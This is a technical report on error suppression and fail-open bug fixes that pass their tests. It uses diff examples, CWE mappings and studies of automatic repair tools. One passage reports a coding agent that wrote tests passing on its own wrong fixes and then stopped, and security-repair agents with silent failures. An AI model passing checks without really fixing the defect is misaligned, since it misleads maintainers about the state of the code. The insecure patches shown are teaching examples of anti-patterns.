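# Error suppression and fail-open behavior in bug fixes that pass their tests

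## What error suppression is and why tests accept it

Error suppression is code that prevents a program from raising, reporting or acting on an error while the program continues. Programmers also call it error hiding or error swallowing, and generally consider it bad practice.

Error suppression often takes the form of a bug fix. An application crashes, and a programmer, an automatic repair tool or a language model changes the code so that the crash no longer happens and every test passes. The change may have corrected the mistake that caused the crash, or it may only have stopped the crash, so that the program continues with an invented value or without a check it needed. The tests can pass in either case. Suppressing the crash might produce an empty chart in a charting program, but in code that decides who may open a file, it can let in people the crash used to keep out.

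### Exceptions, missing values and tests

A program consists largely of functions, named pieces of code that take input, do some work and return a result. When a function cannot do its work, for example because a file does not exist or somebody typed a word where a number belongs, many languages raise an exception. The function stops, and a signal carrying the type of the error passes to the code that called it, then to that code's caller, and so on up the chain. Any caller along the way may contain a handler, which takes over for the types of error it names. If no handler matches, the program crashes, which means that execution stops with an error message, as the Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* explains. A web server usually limits the failure to a single request. The visitor sees a page headed "500 Internal Server Error", and the server logs the details for the maintainers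 and continues serving everyone else.

Exception handlers can be narrow or broad. In Python, the language of the examples below, `except ValueError` matches one family of errors, while a broad catch such as `except Exception` matches nearly all of them, including those the programmer did not foresee. The Python tutorial recommends naming the expected types as specifically as possible and letting other exceptions propagate. For a broad catch, the most common pattern, according to the tutorial, is to log the exception and then raise it again so that a caller can handle it.

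Many crashes start with a missing value. A function searches for a record, finds none and returns null (`None` in Python) to indicate this. The exception occurs only when later code treats that value as a record and tries to read part of it, such as a user's name. The line that crashes may therefore be far from the line that returned null, and a programmer who starts from the error message has to trace the value back to find where the record went missing.

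A test is a short program that runs part of another program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Projects collect their tests in a test suite and run the whole suite before accepting a change. Developers fixing a bug usually add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

### One bug and four patches

Suppose a company keeps documents on a web server. When an employee logs in, the server creates a session, a record that ties her browser to her account number so that she need not log in again on every page. Before the server sends a document, it runs this access check:

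```python
def can_open(session, document):
    user = find_user(session.user_id)
    return user.role in document.allowed_roles
```

Dana logs in on Monday. On Tuesday an administrator deletes her account, but the deletion routine leaves her session in place. On Wednesday her browser sends the old session, `find_user` finds no account and returns `None`, and reading `user.role` raises an exception. Dana is correctly denied the document, but she gets a server error instead of a clear refusal.

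Somebody reports the server error, and a colleague turns the report into a test:

```python
def test_no_server_error_after_deletion():
    browser = log_in(dana)
    delete_account(dana.id)
    response = browser.open("/documents/plan")
    assert response.status != 500
```

The test fails on the code above. Here are four patches that make it pass.

**Patch A** wraps the check in a broad catch and returns "allowed" whenever anything goes wrong.

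```python
def can_open(session, document):
    try:
        user = find_user(session.user_id)
        return user.role in document.allowed_roles
    except Exception:
        return True
```

Dana can now open every document on the server, including those her old role never covered. The handler also catches exceptions unrelated to deleted accounts, so if the database behind `find_user` stops responding, the check returns "allowed" for everybody.

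**Patch B** supplies a role where the real one is missing. This is default substitution.

```python
def can_open(session, document):
    user = find_user(session.user_id)
    role = user.role if user else "member"
    return role in document.allowed_roles
```

Dana can read whatever an ordinary member can read, but not the administrators' documents. Patch B also does less damage than patch A because a database failure still raises an exception and produces a server error. But Dana's request raises no exception, and from the outside it looks like any other member's.

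**Patch C** refuses, and leaves no trace of the reason.

```python
def can_open(session, document):
    user = find_user(session.user_id)
    if user is None:
        return False
    return user.role in document.allowed_roles
```

The new condition is a crash-site guard, a check placed where the program crashed rather than where the missing value arose. Dana gets a proper refusal, but nobody learns that deleted accounts keep live sessions. The next function that relies on a session, perhaps the one that posts comments, will encounter the same missing account.

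**Patch D** refuses, logs the refusal, and changes the deletion routine so that it removes the stale session.

```python
def can_open(session, document):
    user = find_user(session.user_id)
    if user is None:
        log.error("session %s has no account", session.id)
        return False
    return user.role in document.allowed_roles

def delete_account(user_id):
    accounts.delete(user_id)
    sessions.delete_for(user_id)   # new
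```

Dana's browser now has to log in again, and the lookup that used to crash no longer runs. The guard in `can_open` is still useful because sessions that went stale before the patch may remain on the server, and an administrator may delete an account while one of its requests is in progress. In both cases the maintainers get a line in the log.

All four patches pass the test, which checks only that the response status is not 500. With patch A, the server sends the document. With patch B, it sends the document if members may read the plan. With patch C, it sends a refusal, and with patch D, it sends the login page.

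### What the four patches have in common, and what they do not

In research on automatic repair, *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) uses "plausible" for patches that produce correct outputs on every input in the test suite. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a plausible patch, which passes all the tests, from a correct one, which "fixes and only fixes the bug". Newer work adds other automatic checks to the test suite, so this report uses "plausible" slightly more broadly, for a patch that passes every available automatic check, whether or not it is correct. Patches A to D are all plausible in this sense.

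Three separate questions tell them apart. Is the error hidden? Is the defect repaired? Does failure lead to permission?

| | Is the error hidden? | Is the defect repaired? | Does failure lead to permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | No: server error and log entry | No | No |
| A: broad catch, "allowed" | Yes, with every other error in the check | No | Yes, for every document |
| B: default role "member" | Yes | No | Yes, for whatever members may open |
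| C: silent refusal | Yes | No | No |
| D: logged refusal, session removed | No | Yes | No |

On the first question, maintainers can still learn of the error from the log under patch D, though the patch may look like a borderline case because it too stops the exception. Catching an exception is not wrong in itself. The Python library Requests has a function that checks whether a piece of text is a valid internet address by trying to convert it, and returns "no" if the conversion raises an exception. The exception shows that the text is not a valid address, so handling it loses no information.

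The second question separates root-cause fixes from symptom fixes. A root-cause fix corrects the defect where the program's state first goes wrong, which here is the deletion routine. A symptom fix, such as patch A, B or C, prevents the observed failure but leaves the defect in place. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for security bugs in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*. They say a good patch repairs the broken assumption at the source of the vulnerability, while a shallow one only stops the crash. They add that even developers who know a codebase well often write symptom fixes. Some researchers therefore refuse to treat the developer's own patch as proof of the root cause.

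The third question is what happens to the guarded action when a check or component fails. If the action goes ahead, the code fails open; if the code refuses the action, it fails closed. Patches A and B fail open. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines failing open more broadly, as any design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than it could have chosen. Its examples include selecting the weakest encryption available and a network switch that may revert to broadcasting all traffic when its address table overflows. The switch normally sends each message only to its addressee, but an attacker who floods the table could then listen in. MITRE attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps things running and spares administrators support work, instead of failing safe.

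The table also shows that a symptom fix can fail closed. Patch C does, and it is as safe as patch D in deciding whether to grant access. Its drawbacks are that the stale session survives and that nothing reports it. Reviewers who equate symptom fixes with security holes will judge patch C too harshly and may overlook combinations that the table leaves out. For example, a programmer could repair the deletion routine but also wrap the access check in patch A's broad catch. That fix would correct the defect and still fail open on the next database outage. Another programmer could log the missing account and then grant access anyway, which fails open without hiding the error.

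The original code failed closed by accident, because a function that crashes halfway cannot return "allowed". Patches A and B pass the test that the original code failed, but they can fail open, which is a worse fault in an access check than crashing.

### Tests that check only for the absence of a crash

In testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether a program behaved correctly. Dana's test uses a weak oracle, a comparison with status 500. A test that checked for a refusal would reject patches A and B, but patch C would still pass.

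Weak oracles of this kind occur in real projects. Xiong and colleagues describe a bug from Defects4J, a benchmark of Java defects, in which drawing a pie chart without data raised an unwanted exception. The repair tool jKali inserted `if (true) return;` at the top of the drawing function, so the function never draws anything. The test for the bug called the function on a chart without data and checked that no exception occurred. A second test did the same with a chart that contained one empty value. Both tests passed because the patched function returns before it can raise an exception.

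jKali takes its name and method from Kali, a tool that repairs programs only by removing functionality. Qi and colleagues built Kali and used it to show how little a passing test suite can prove. They also found that some acceptance tests in earlier repair research checked only a program's exit code, the number it returns to the operating system when it ends. Zero conventionally means success, so these tests accepted any patch that made the program return zero, regardless of what the program printed. Qi and colleagues call such a test a weak proxy.

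A test can check actual output and still be too weak. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026), a paper on tests that language models write from bug reports, gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics that printed certain fractions without the necessary brackets. The paper tries three tests for this bug on the right fix and on a wrong one, which rewrites the expression beforehand so that it never reaches the faulty code. The test that the paper calls "rigorous" checks for the exact output the library should print, so it accepts the right fix and rejects the wrong one. The "lax" test checks only that the output differs from the known wrong string, so it accepts both fixes. The "misaligned" test requires the form that the wrong fix produces, so it rejects the right fix.

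In the same paper, a coding agent (OpenHands running GPT-5-mini) wrote both the fix and the test for each bug in a benchmark. It failed to resolve 166 of the bugs. In 80 of these cases, its test met the usual standard of failing on the buggy code and passing on the reference fix, but the test also passed on the agent's wrong fix, and the agent stopped there. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found a related problem in agents that repair security flaws, confirming 170 silent failures in 1,030 repair runs. That count is not limited to error suppression.

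Security repair usually adds another oracle. The tool replays the proof of concept (PoC), an input that reliably triggers the vulnerability, and may also try many variants of it. This improves on a test suite alone, but a patch can still stop the crash on every replayed input while the defect stays reachable by another path through the program, as Dana's stale session stays reachable through the comment function. Wang and colleagues ran into this in their own evaluation. Running the test suite and replaying the PoC and its variants did not distinguish their repair tool from OpenAI's Codex, but human experts who compared the patches without knowing where they came from found a difference.

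### Tests that never reach the failure

Even a test with a strong oracle checks the code only on inputs somebody thought of. Patch A behaves worst when the database fails, and Dana's test never triggers that failure.

Xiong and colleagues describe a case of weak test inputs from the same Java benchmark. A text-replacement function crashed when its list of search terms contained a missing entry. The right fix skips that entry, but the repair tool Nopol produced a patch that skipped the entire loop whenever an unrelated setting was off. In the existing tests, that setting happened to be off in every case that used to crash and on in every case that used to work. None of the crashing cases contained any text to replace, so skipping the loop still gave the correct output. All the tests passed, even though they compared the output properly.

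In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora and Fraser measured how often tests exercise failure in 25 Python systems. Ten are popular projects, such as the web framework Flask and the code checker Pylint, and 15 are modules of Python's standard library. The researchers ran each system's own test suite, 14,177 tests in all, under a monitoring tool that recorded every method call and every exception. (A method is, roughly, a function that belongs to an object.) The tests executed 5,372 methods, and 1,150 of them (21.4%) raised an exception at least once.

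Within those 1,150 methods, the median share of calls that raised an exception was 10%. For a quarter of the methods the share was 1% or less, and for another quarter it was 48% or more. One method in Python's email module received 9,188 calls during testing, and only one, with an empty string as input, raised an exception. The proportion of methods that raised exceptions also varied by system, from 5.6% in a tool that corrects mistyped commands to 53.3% in the small module that reads CSV files.

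These figures support the common view that tests mostly follow the path on which everything works, with two caveats. The 78.6% of methods that never raised an exception include some that cannot fail and others whose failure path no test reached, and the study does not separate the two. Also, in about 12% of the exception-raising methods, at least 90% of the calls ended in an exception because the programmer used it as an ordinary way to leave a loop or answer a yes-or-no question. These methods raise the overall numbers but are not evidence of how well the tests cover real failures.

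A test can trigger an exception without checking what the program does afterwards. The address function in Requests raised 15 exceptions during testing. Two came from a test about invalid addresses, and the other 13 came up incidentally in tests of other features. Hora and Fraser counted exceptions but did not examine whether any test checked the program's behaviour afterwards, so the share of failures that tests both trigger and check must be lower than the share they trigger.

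The sample is also limited to 25 widely used Python systems, and Hora and Fraser warn against generalizing the results to other languages or projects. The Java studies they review had similar results. In one of them, about 13% of tests exercised exceptional behaviour.

Finally, the count includes only failures that raise an exception. It would have included the original `can_open` in the exception-raising group once somebody wrote Dana's test. With patch B, the same test produces a made-up role and no exception, so the count would return the function to the group of methods that appear never to fail.

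## Recognising error suppression in a diff

Reviewers usually see a bug fix as a diff, which lists the lines the change removes (marked with a minus sign) and adds (marked with a plus sign). Error suppression takes eight common forms in a diff, most of them only a few lines long. Each form resembles a harmless change, so a reviewer who spots one has to read further to tell whether the fix suppresses an error.

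### Broad catch

A shop's program crashes while reading a file of orders because one date has an unusual format. Somebody writes this fix in Python:

```diff
 def load_orders(path):
-    with open(path) as f:
-        return parse_orders(f.read())
+    try:
+        with open(path) as f:
+            return parse_orders(f.read())
+    except Exception:
+        log.warning("no orders found")
+        return []
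```

The handler catches a wider type than the error in the bug report, and the `try` encloses more than the line that failed. The crash involved a date, but the new handler also catches a missing file, a file the program has no permission to read, and any exception caused by a later mistake in `parse_orders`. In all these cases the shop appears to have had no orders.

In Java, `catch (Exception e)` handles every type of exception. MITRE's *CWE-396* gives an example in which it replaces separate handlers for three types. If somebody later changes the called function to throw a fourth type, the compiler can report the missing handler in the original code, but not in the shorter version. The single handler also catches errors such as the use of a null value, which the programmer never meant to handle there.

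JavaScript's `catch` does not name a type, so every handler is broad unless its body checks the error and rethrows unexpected ones. Go and Rust return ordinary errors as values and reserve panics for crashes. The nearest equivalents of a broad catch are `recover()` in Go and `catch_unwind` in Rust, which stop a panic.

A program that processes a queue of jobs may reasonably catch any exception a job raises, log it in full, mark the job as failed and start the next one, because the failure remains visible.

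### Empty handler

Java requires a function either to handle certain exceptions or to declare them with `throws`. An empty handler is the quickest way to satisfy the compiler:

```diff
-String readFile(String name) throws IOException {
-    return Files.readString(Path.of(name));
+String readFile(String name) {
+    String text = null;
+    try {
+        text = Files.readString(Path.of(name));
+    } catch (IOException e) {
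+        // cannot happen
+    }
+    return text;
 }
```

Callers used to get an exception when the file was missing. Now they get null, and the program crashes later in another function or carries on without the text. The missing `throws` and the confident comment are warning signs. MITRE's *CWE-390* contains a similar function, with a comment that the handler exists only to make the code compile. The Python equivalent is `except OSError: pass`, and the JavaScript equivalents are `catch {}` and, on a promise, `.catch(() => {})`.

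*An Exploratory Study on Exception Handling Bugs in Java Programs* (Ebert, Castor and Serebrenik, 2015) examined 220 exception-handling bugs from Eclipse, a programming environment, and Tomcat, a web server. Developers frequently used empty handlers in their patches, even when fixing faulty exception handling, and often added a comment that the exception never occurs in practice. Only two of the 220 bugs came from an empty handler, so the comments may usually be right. However, the researchers found the bugs by searching reports for words such as "exception" and "throw". A user affected by a swallowed exception doesn't see it and has little reason to use those words, so the search probably missed such bugs.

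The Software Engineering Institute's secure-coding standard for Java requires an exception handler to recover, pass the exception on, or throw a more suitable one, so that the program continues only in a valid state. An empty handler can meet this requirement. If a program tries to delete a temporary file that is already gone, `except FileNotFoundError: pass` is correct because the file was meant to be removed anyway.

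### Default substitution

In Rust, a function that can fail returns a `Result`, which holds either a value or an error. One changed call is enough to discard the error:

```diff
-let price: u32 = field.parse()?;
+let price: u32 = field.parse().unwrap_or_default();
```

The question mark in the old line passes a conversion error to the caller. The new line replaces the error with the type's default value, which is zero for a number. If a supplier writes "n/a" in the price column, the article now gets a price of zero.

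Python programmers get the same effect by changing `prices[item]` to `prices.get(item, 0)`, and JavaScript programmers by adding `?? 0`. In Go, looking up a missing key in a map of numbers returns zero by default. The longer form `price, ok := prices[item]` also reports whether the key exists, so a reviewer should ask why a diff drops the `ok`.

A default value is sometimes correct. A program that counts words can use `counts.get(word, 0)` because a word it has not yet seen has occurred zero times. The corrected code in MITRE's *CWE-1069*, the entry on empty handlers, is a harder case. Its handler for a division by zero logs the error and sets the result to -1. But -1 is also the correct result of dividing 3 by -3, so later code cannot tell from the result whether the division failed. Although MITRE labels this version good, it is default substitution in a program that goes on to use the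 number, even with the error logged.

### Skipped validation

A program written in Go downloads its own updates. Before installing one, it fetches a checksum, a short fingerprint of the correct file, and compares it with the file it received. Users complain that updates fail whenever the checksum server is down, and a programmer changes the code:

```diff
 sum, err := fetchChecksum(url)
-if err != nil {
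-    return err
-}
-if sum != sha256Hex(file) {
+if err == nil && sum != sha256Hex(file) {
     return errors.New("checksum mismatch")
 }
 return install(file)
```

The complaint goes away, but the program now fails open, installing an unchecked file when the server is down. In a diff, this appears as a new condition in front of an existing check, which makes the check run in fewer cases. The same kind of condition is harmless for an optional field, as in `if phone != "" && !validPhone(phone)`, because an empty field contains no phone number to validate.

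JavaScript's optional chaining operator, `?.`, is only two characters long but can cause code to skip a check. It returns `undefined` instead of crashing when the object to its left is missing, and an `if` treats `undefined` as false. In a rule that forbids something, such as `if (user?.banned) return refuse()`, the operator fails open, because a visitor with no user record gets past the ban. In a rule that permits something, such as `if (user?.isAdmin) return allow()`, it fails closed, because a visitor with no user record does not get administrator access.

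### Crash-site guard

Optional chaining is also the shortest crash-site guard:

```diff
-sendReceipt(order.customer.email);
+sendReceipt(order.customer?.email);
```

The program used to crash at this line when an order had no customer. Now it tries to send a receipt to an undefined address, and nobody finds out why the customer is missing. The diff changes only the line named in the error message, not the code that creates or stores orders.

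Ebert and colleagues reproduce a real patch from Eclipse with the same shape. Eclipse crashed on a null value, and the developers added a guard, abridged here:

```diff
+if (fileName == null) return null;  // wildcard: no Java element
 ITypeBinding declaringTypeBinding = getDeclaringClass();
```

The comment distinguishes this fix from error suppression because it shows that the developers had established why the file name was missing. Java's wildcard types, such as the question mark in `List<?>`, have no corresponding element in the source code, so a missing file name is normal for them and returning null is accurate. A reviewer still has to check that the callers accept null.

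### Clamped or altered values

Clamping forces a value into an allowed range. In this C example, the program crashed when a message was longer than the buffer, the fixed block of memory reserved for it:

```diff
-memcpy(buf, msg->data, msg->len);
+memcpy(buf, msg->data, MIN(msg->len, sizeof buf));
```

The patch improves security by stopping the program from writing past the end of the buffer. But the program now cuts off the end of a long message and treats the rest as complete. Rejecting the message with an error would have prevented the overflow without damaging the data.

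Other tokens to look for are `max`, `abs` and the remainder operator `%`. Rust's `saturating_sub` returns zero when an unsigned subtraction would go below zero. Python's `decode(errors="ignore")` drops any bytes it cannot decode. Clamping is legitimate when the range is part of what the user asked for, as with a volume control that stops at 100.

### Ignored error codes

Functions in C usually report failure through their return value, and a caller can simply not look at it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Error Delayed Is Not Error Handled*, trace an example through the Linux kernel. This patch corrected a function that writes data to a device:

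```diff
-    spi_sync(flash->spi, &message);
+    ret = spi_sync(flash->spi, &message);
+    if (ret)
+        return ret;
```

A patch that suppresses the error does the opposite by deleting the variable and the `if`. In version 4.0, kernel developers made the underlying transfer function validate each message and return an error if validation failed, but the write function discarded that error until version 4.16.

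Liu and colleagues examined 876 pieces of error-handling code in Linux and ten applications. In 153 cases, at least one function that the error reached still mishandled it in a later version. On average, these errors passed through 16.7 functions, and developers took 44.1 days to finish the repair. A reviewer who sees a patch return a new error should therefore also read the callers, which may be outside the diff.

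In Go, the underscore in `data, _ := os.ReadFile(path)` discards the error, and in Rust `let _ = file.sync_all();` does the same. In JavaScript, a programmer can call an asynchronous function without awaiting its result. Ignoring the result is usually harmless when a program closes a file it has only read. MITRE's *CWE-754* describes a case where it causes harm, in which a program reads a one-kilobyte file for each user into the same block of memory without checking how many bytes it read. If one user's file is shorter, the rest of the block still holds the previous user's data.

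### A fallback that keeps the faulty path alive

A company's new tax module fails on some invoices because its table of rates is incomplete. The fix calls the old module in those cases:

```diff
-return new_module.tax(invoice)
+try:
+    return new_module.tax(invoice)
+except MissingRate:
+    return old_module.tax(invoice)
```

This is harder to spot than the other forms because the handler names one specific exception and the result is a real calculation. But the new module's table stays incomplete, and some customers now pay tax at the old module's rates. The reviewer has to find out whether the second path is as good as the first. Asking another server for the same record is a sound fallback if both servers hold current copies. MITRE's *CWE-703* lists an unsound fallback in a JavaScript cryptocurrency library, which could switch to an insecure random-number function instead of reporting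 a failure. This led to Bitcoin wallets with non-unique keys.

Retrying an operation until it succeeds is a related form of error suppression. Retries are appropriate when a network occasionally drops a message, but they also hide timing bugs, which then return when the machine is busier.

### How the forms map to MITRE's catalogue

MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) gives reviewers and tools shared numbers for these weaknesses, but it divides them differently. The table lists the closest entries.

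| Form | Closest CWE entries |
|---|---|
| Broad catch | 396, Declaration of Catch for Generic Exception |
| Empty handler | 1069, Empty Exception Block; 390, Detection of Error Condition Without Action |
| Default substitution | 392, Missing Report of Error Condition |
| Skipped validation | 754, Improper Check for Unusual or Exceptional Conditions; 636 if the action goes ahead |
| Crash-site guard | 390, if the guard reports nothing |
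| Clamped or altered values | 755, Improper Handling of Exceptional Conditions |
| Ignored error codes | 252, Unchecked Return Value |
| Fallback | 392; 636 if the second path is less secure |

CWE-390 applies when code detects a specific error and does nothing about it. CWE-636, currently titled "Not Failing Securely" with "Failing Open" as an alternate term, describes an outcome, so it can accompany any of the eight forms. MITRE D3FEND's *Improper Handling of Exceptional Conditions* defines CWE-755 as failing to handle an exceptional condition or handling it incorrectly, which fits almost everything in this section. CWE-703 is broader still, and MITRE discourages using it to classify actual vulnerabilities.

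Older reports and tools often cite CWE-391, "Unchecked Error Condition". MITRE deprecated the entry in version 5.0 of the catalogue, released on 28 October 2026, and added a notice that it should not be used for classification. According to the notice, the entry had combined three different problems: an empty handler, an unchecked return value, and an uncaught exception. An uncaught exception is close to the opposite of error suppression, so a count of old CWE-391 reports is a poor measure of how common suppression is.

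### Faulty error handlers in distributed systems

The most cited evidence on the harm such handlers cause comes from code that people wrote. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) studied 198 randomly selected, user-reported failures in five systems that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, the Hadoop Distributed File System, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. All five are designed to survive the loss of individual machines. The researchers used the failure reports and the discussions between users and developers to reconstruct how each failure developed.

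In 48 of the 198 cases the failure was catastrophic, meaning that most or all users suffered an outage or lost data. Of these, 92% resulted from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors that the software had explicitly signalled. The mistake in the handler was trivial in 35% of the catastrophic failures, and simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the faults behind 58%. Many failures needed an unusual sequence of events that ordinary tests are unlikely to produce, but a test can trigger the handler directly.

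Yuan and colleagues then built Aspirator, a static checker that examines source code without running it. It looks for handlers that are empty or only write to the log, handlers that catch an overly general exception and shut the system down, and handlers with a comment such as "TODO" or "FIXME". They ran it on nine distributed systems, and developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the bugs and bad practices it found. The researchers estimate that using Aspirator and fixing what it found would have prevented over 30% of the catastrophic failures.

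The 92% figure covers every kind of wrong handling, not only error suppression. It includes recovery code that was meant to fix the problem but failed, and handlers that respond too drastically, such as by shutting down a whole cluster over a minor error. It also applies only to the worst failures. Ebert and colleagues found that exception-handling bugs made up 0.35% of reports for the Eclipse components they studied and 1.87% for Tomcat. The two studies cover different software and count different things, so they do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that faulty handlers are a small share of reported bugs but may account for a large share of the worst outages in distributed systems.

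### What linters flag and what they miss

Linters, the static checkers that programmers run routinely while they work, are good at finding empty handlers. CodeQL's *Poor error handling* documents a rule for C# with a precision rating of "very-high", though its severity is only "recommendation". Qt's *CWE 1069* describes a similar rule, and *Empty Catch Block*, from the small vendor Shoulder, describes one for JavaScript and TypeScript. Python's Ruff and JavaScript's ESLint also have such rules. A comment inside the block, such as "cannot happen", is enough to satisfy some of them. ESLint's `no-empty` accepts a block that contains a comment, while Qt's rule accepts one only if the user turns on an option.

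Some rules also flag broad catches, including the one in Qt's *CWE-396* and Ruff's optional `BLE001`. Ruff's rule exempts handlers that re-raise the error or log it with full details. Changing `log.warning` to `log.exception` in the orders example would therefore satisfy Ruff's rule, but the shop would still appear to have had no orders.

The Rust compiler warns when a program drops a `Result` without using it, but `let _ =` silences the warning. For Go, a separate tool called errcheck reports ignored errors, but by default not those assigned to the underscore. Both tools treat the underscore as a sign that the programmer meant to discard the error, so a reviewer has to judge whether that was wise.

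MITRE's ratings follow the same division. It rates automated static analysis highly effective for broad catches, empty handlers and errors that are detected but not acted on, though it says the analysis finds only "some instances". Its entry for failing open lists no detection method. For the broad family in CWE-703, MITRE cites a 2014 survey that rated manual code review and fault injection (making a component fail on purpose) as highly cost-effective, and source-code analysers as cost-effective only for partial coverage. The vendor Shoulder advertises rules for security checks that fail open in Go and Node.js in *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, but gives no measurement of how often the rules are right.

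The remaining forms can look reasonable in the lines that a rule examines. `counts.get(word, 0)` and `prices.get(item, 0)` have the same structure, and only someone who knows what a missing price means can tell that the second is wrong. The syntax doesn't show whether a null value is legitimate, whether a limit belongs to the specification, or whether an old tax module is still accurate. A team can still have a script list every `?.`, `??`, `unwrap_or`, `min` or default argument that a diff adds. Most of the results will be harmless, but the list shows a reviewer where to start.

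### Questions to ask of an added condition or handler

1. Which error prompted the change, and does the new code catch or avoid anything beyond it?
2. Where did the bad value or state first arise, and does the diff change that place?
3. What value does the program continue with, and can later code distinguish it from a real one?
4. If the code guards an action, does the action go ahead when the check fails or cannot run?
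5. Who will find out the next time this happens, and will the record include the original error?
6. Do the callers, including those outside the diff, handle the new return value or error?
7. What specific fact makes it safe to continue, and does the code or the bug report establish that fact?

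## How often repair tools suppress errors when fixing ordinary bugs

Researchers usually check whether a repair tool's patch is correct, and seldom whether it hides an error. None of the studies in this section counts error suppression directly, but several allow a rough estimate. The repair tools of the 2010s often passed their tests by deleting code, including safety checks. Language models more often leave the faulty code in place and add a condition around it. In a 2026 study of Python bug fixes by language models, about 6% of the patches that passed were of types that usually suppress an error, though the true share could well be higher.

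### Early tools that deleted the failing code

GenProg, the best-known early repair tool, changes a C program by deleting statements or copying in others from elsewhere in the program, and favours changes that pass more tests. A 2012 paper reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large programs. Qi and colleagues re-examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs. The related tools RSRepair and AE did little better, producing correct patches for 2 of 24 bugs and 3 of 105 bugs respectively.

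Part of the gap came from the evaluation, which failed open in one case. PHP's test script is itself written in PHP, and GenProg's evaluation ran it on the copy of PHP that GenProg had just patched. The evaluation ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash, so it could accept a patch that broke PHP badly enough to crash the test script. Only 29 of the 196 patches reported for PHP were plausible.

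Across all the programs, 110 of GenProg's 414 patches were plausible, and 104 of those had the same effect as a single deletion. They removed a statement or a block of code, or inserted a `return` or `exit` that skipped what followed. The same was true of 37 of 44 plausible patches for RSRepair and 22 of 27 for AE. Qi and colleagues explain that often only the failing test used the feature that contained the bug, so deleting the feature's code made that test pass without making any other test fail.

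Sometimes the deleted code was a security check:

- The image library libtiff had a check against integer overflow, which happens when a calculation produces a number too large for the memory reserved for it. The check was badly written and rejected valid input. The patches deleted it, which brought back a known vulnerability, CVE-2006-2025, that lets a remote attacker run code of their choice.
- A compiler called fbc had a check against writing past the end of a buffer, and the check was too strict. The patches removed it and made the overflow possible.
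- The web server lighttpd refused to start if its configuration file contained an unknown setting. The patches removed that check, so the server started anyway.

In the first two cases, the test suite contained an input that the check wrongly rejected, but none that it should have rejected. A patch that deletes such a check removes the validation entirely, so the program fails open for every later input. Qi and colleagues count the lighttpd patch as a possible benefit because the server keeps running despite a bad configuration file, and they compare it to the common practice of switching off internal checks in production. Whether it is a benefit depends on the setting, since an administrator who misspells the name of a security option would get a running server without that protection.

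Some patches deleted a feature without suppressing an error, which left gzip, for example, unable to decompress some ordinary files. Qi and colleagues did not sort the deletions by whether an error disappeared, so 104 of 110 measures how often the tool deleted code, not how often it hid errors.

### Kali, a tool that can only delete

Kali, a deletion-only tool by Qi and colleagues, makes three kinds of change. It can force an `if` condition to be always true or always false, delete a statement, or insert a `return`. The inserted `return` gives null if the function returns a pointer. If the function returns an integer, Kali tries 0 and then -1. Returning these made-up values is a form of default substitution, and a caller may well mistake them for real ones.

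Kali, which can only remove functionality, found plausible patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3. This equals AE's result and exceeds GenProg's, although both tools searched a much larger set of changes. The comparison is as much evidence about the test suites as about the tools. Qi and colleagues argue that a limited test suite may be adequate for human developers, who know what a program is for, but not for a tool whose only goal is to pass it.

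They also gave GenProg better tests, adding a case to expose each wrong patch and fixing the faulty evaluation. GenProg then produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests against those too, it produced no patches. Stronger tests stopped the tool from deleting functionality but didn't lead it to correct repairs, probably because its set of possible changes rarely contained one.

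### The same problem in Java

In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise with three tools on 224 bugs from Defects4J, the benchmark that contains the pie-chart bug described earlier. The tools were Java versions of GenProg and Kali (jGenProg and jKali) and Nopol, which can only change a condition or add one. Together they produced 84 plausible patches for 47 of the bugs. The researchers read every patch and judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect. They left 12 undecided because they did not know the software well enough.

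| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg (C) | 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair (C) | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE (C) | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (C) | 105 | 27 | 3 |
| jGenProg (Java) | 224 | 27 | 5, and 4 undecided |
| jKali (Java) | 224 | 22 | 1, and 3 undecided |
| Nopol (Java) | 224 | 35 | 5, and 5 undecided |

One of the jKali patches shows how a deletion turns a visible error into bad data. A method in a mathematics library returns a list of randomly drawn values. It crashed when the values were of different types, because the list accepted only the type of the first. jKali's patch, shortened here, removes the line that fills the list:

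```diff
 for (int i = 0; i < sampleSize; i++) {
-    out[i] = sample();
 }
 return out;
```

The method no longer crashes, but it returns a list of the right length in which every entry is null. The test for the bug requested one value and checked only that the list had one entry, so it passed. Any program that uses the list will fail somewhere else or treat the nulls as data.

Nopol's results show that an added condition is not a bad sign in itself. In another library, stopping a suspended timer overwrote its saved stop time. The developers added a condition so that the method sets the stop time only while the timer is running. Nopol's condition looks different but has the same effect. This guard fixes the root cause, because the missing condition was the defect.

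The researchers had written all three tools themselves. One researcher judged each patch and then discussed it with another, and they published their reasoning so that others could check it. They examined only the first patch that each tool found for a bug, so a later patch may have been correct.

### Forbidding the edits

*Anti-patterns in Search-Based Program Repair* (Tan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) examined plausible but wrong patches from GenProg and from SPR, a newer tool that often works by changing or adding conditions. About 14% of each tool's wrong patches deleted error code. Among GenProg's wrong patches, 28% deleted an `if` statement. Among SPR's, 39% inserted a condition that is never true, which disables the code behind it without deleting a line. Forbidding tools to delete checks, the obvious remedy for the early tools, would not block these insertions.

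The researchers used these patches to define seven forbidden edits, which they call anti-patterns. Several are forms of error suppression. One rule prohibits removing `return` and `exit` statements, internal checks, and calls to functions with "error" in their name. It would reject a GenProg patch to a libtiff tool that reads PPM image files. The original tool printed an error message and exited when it received a file of another type. The patch deleted the call to `exit`.

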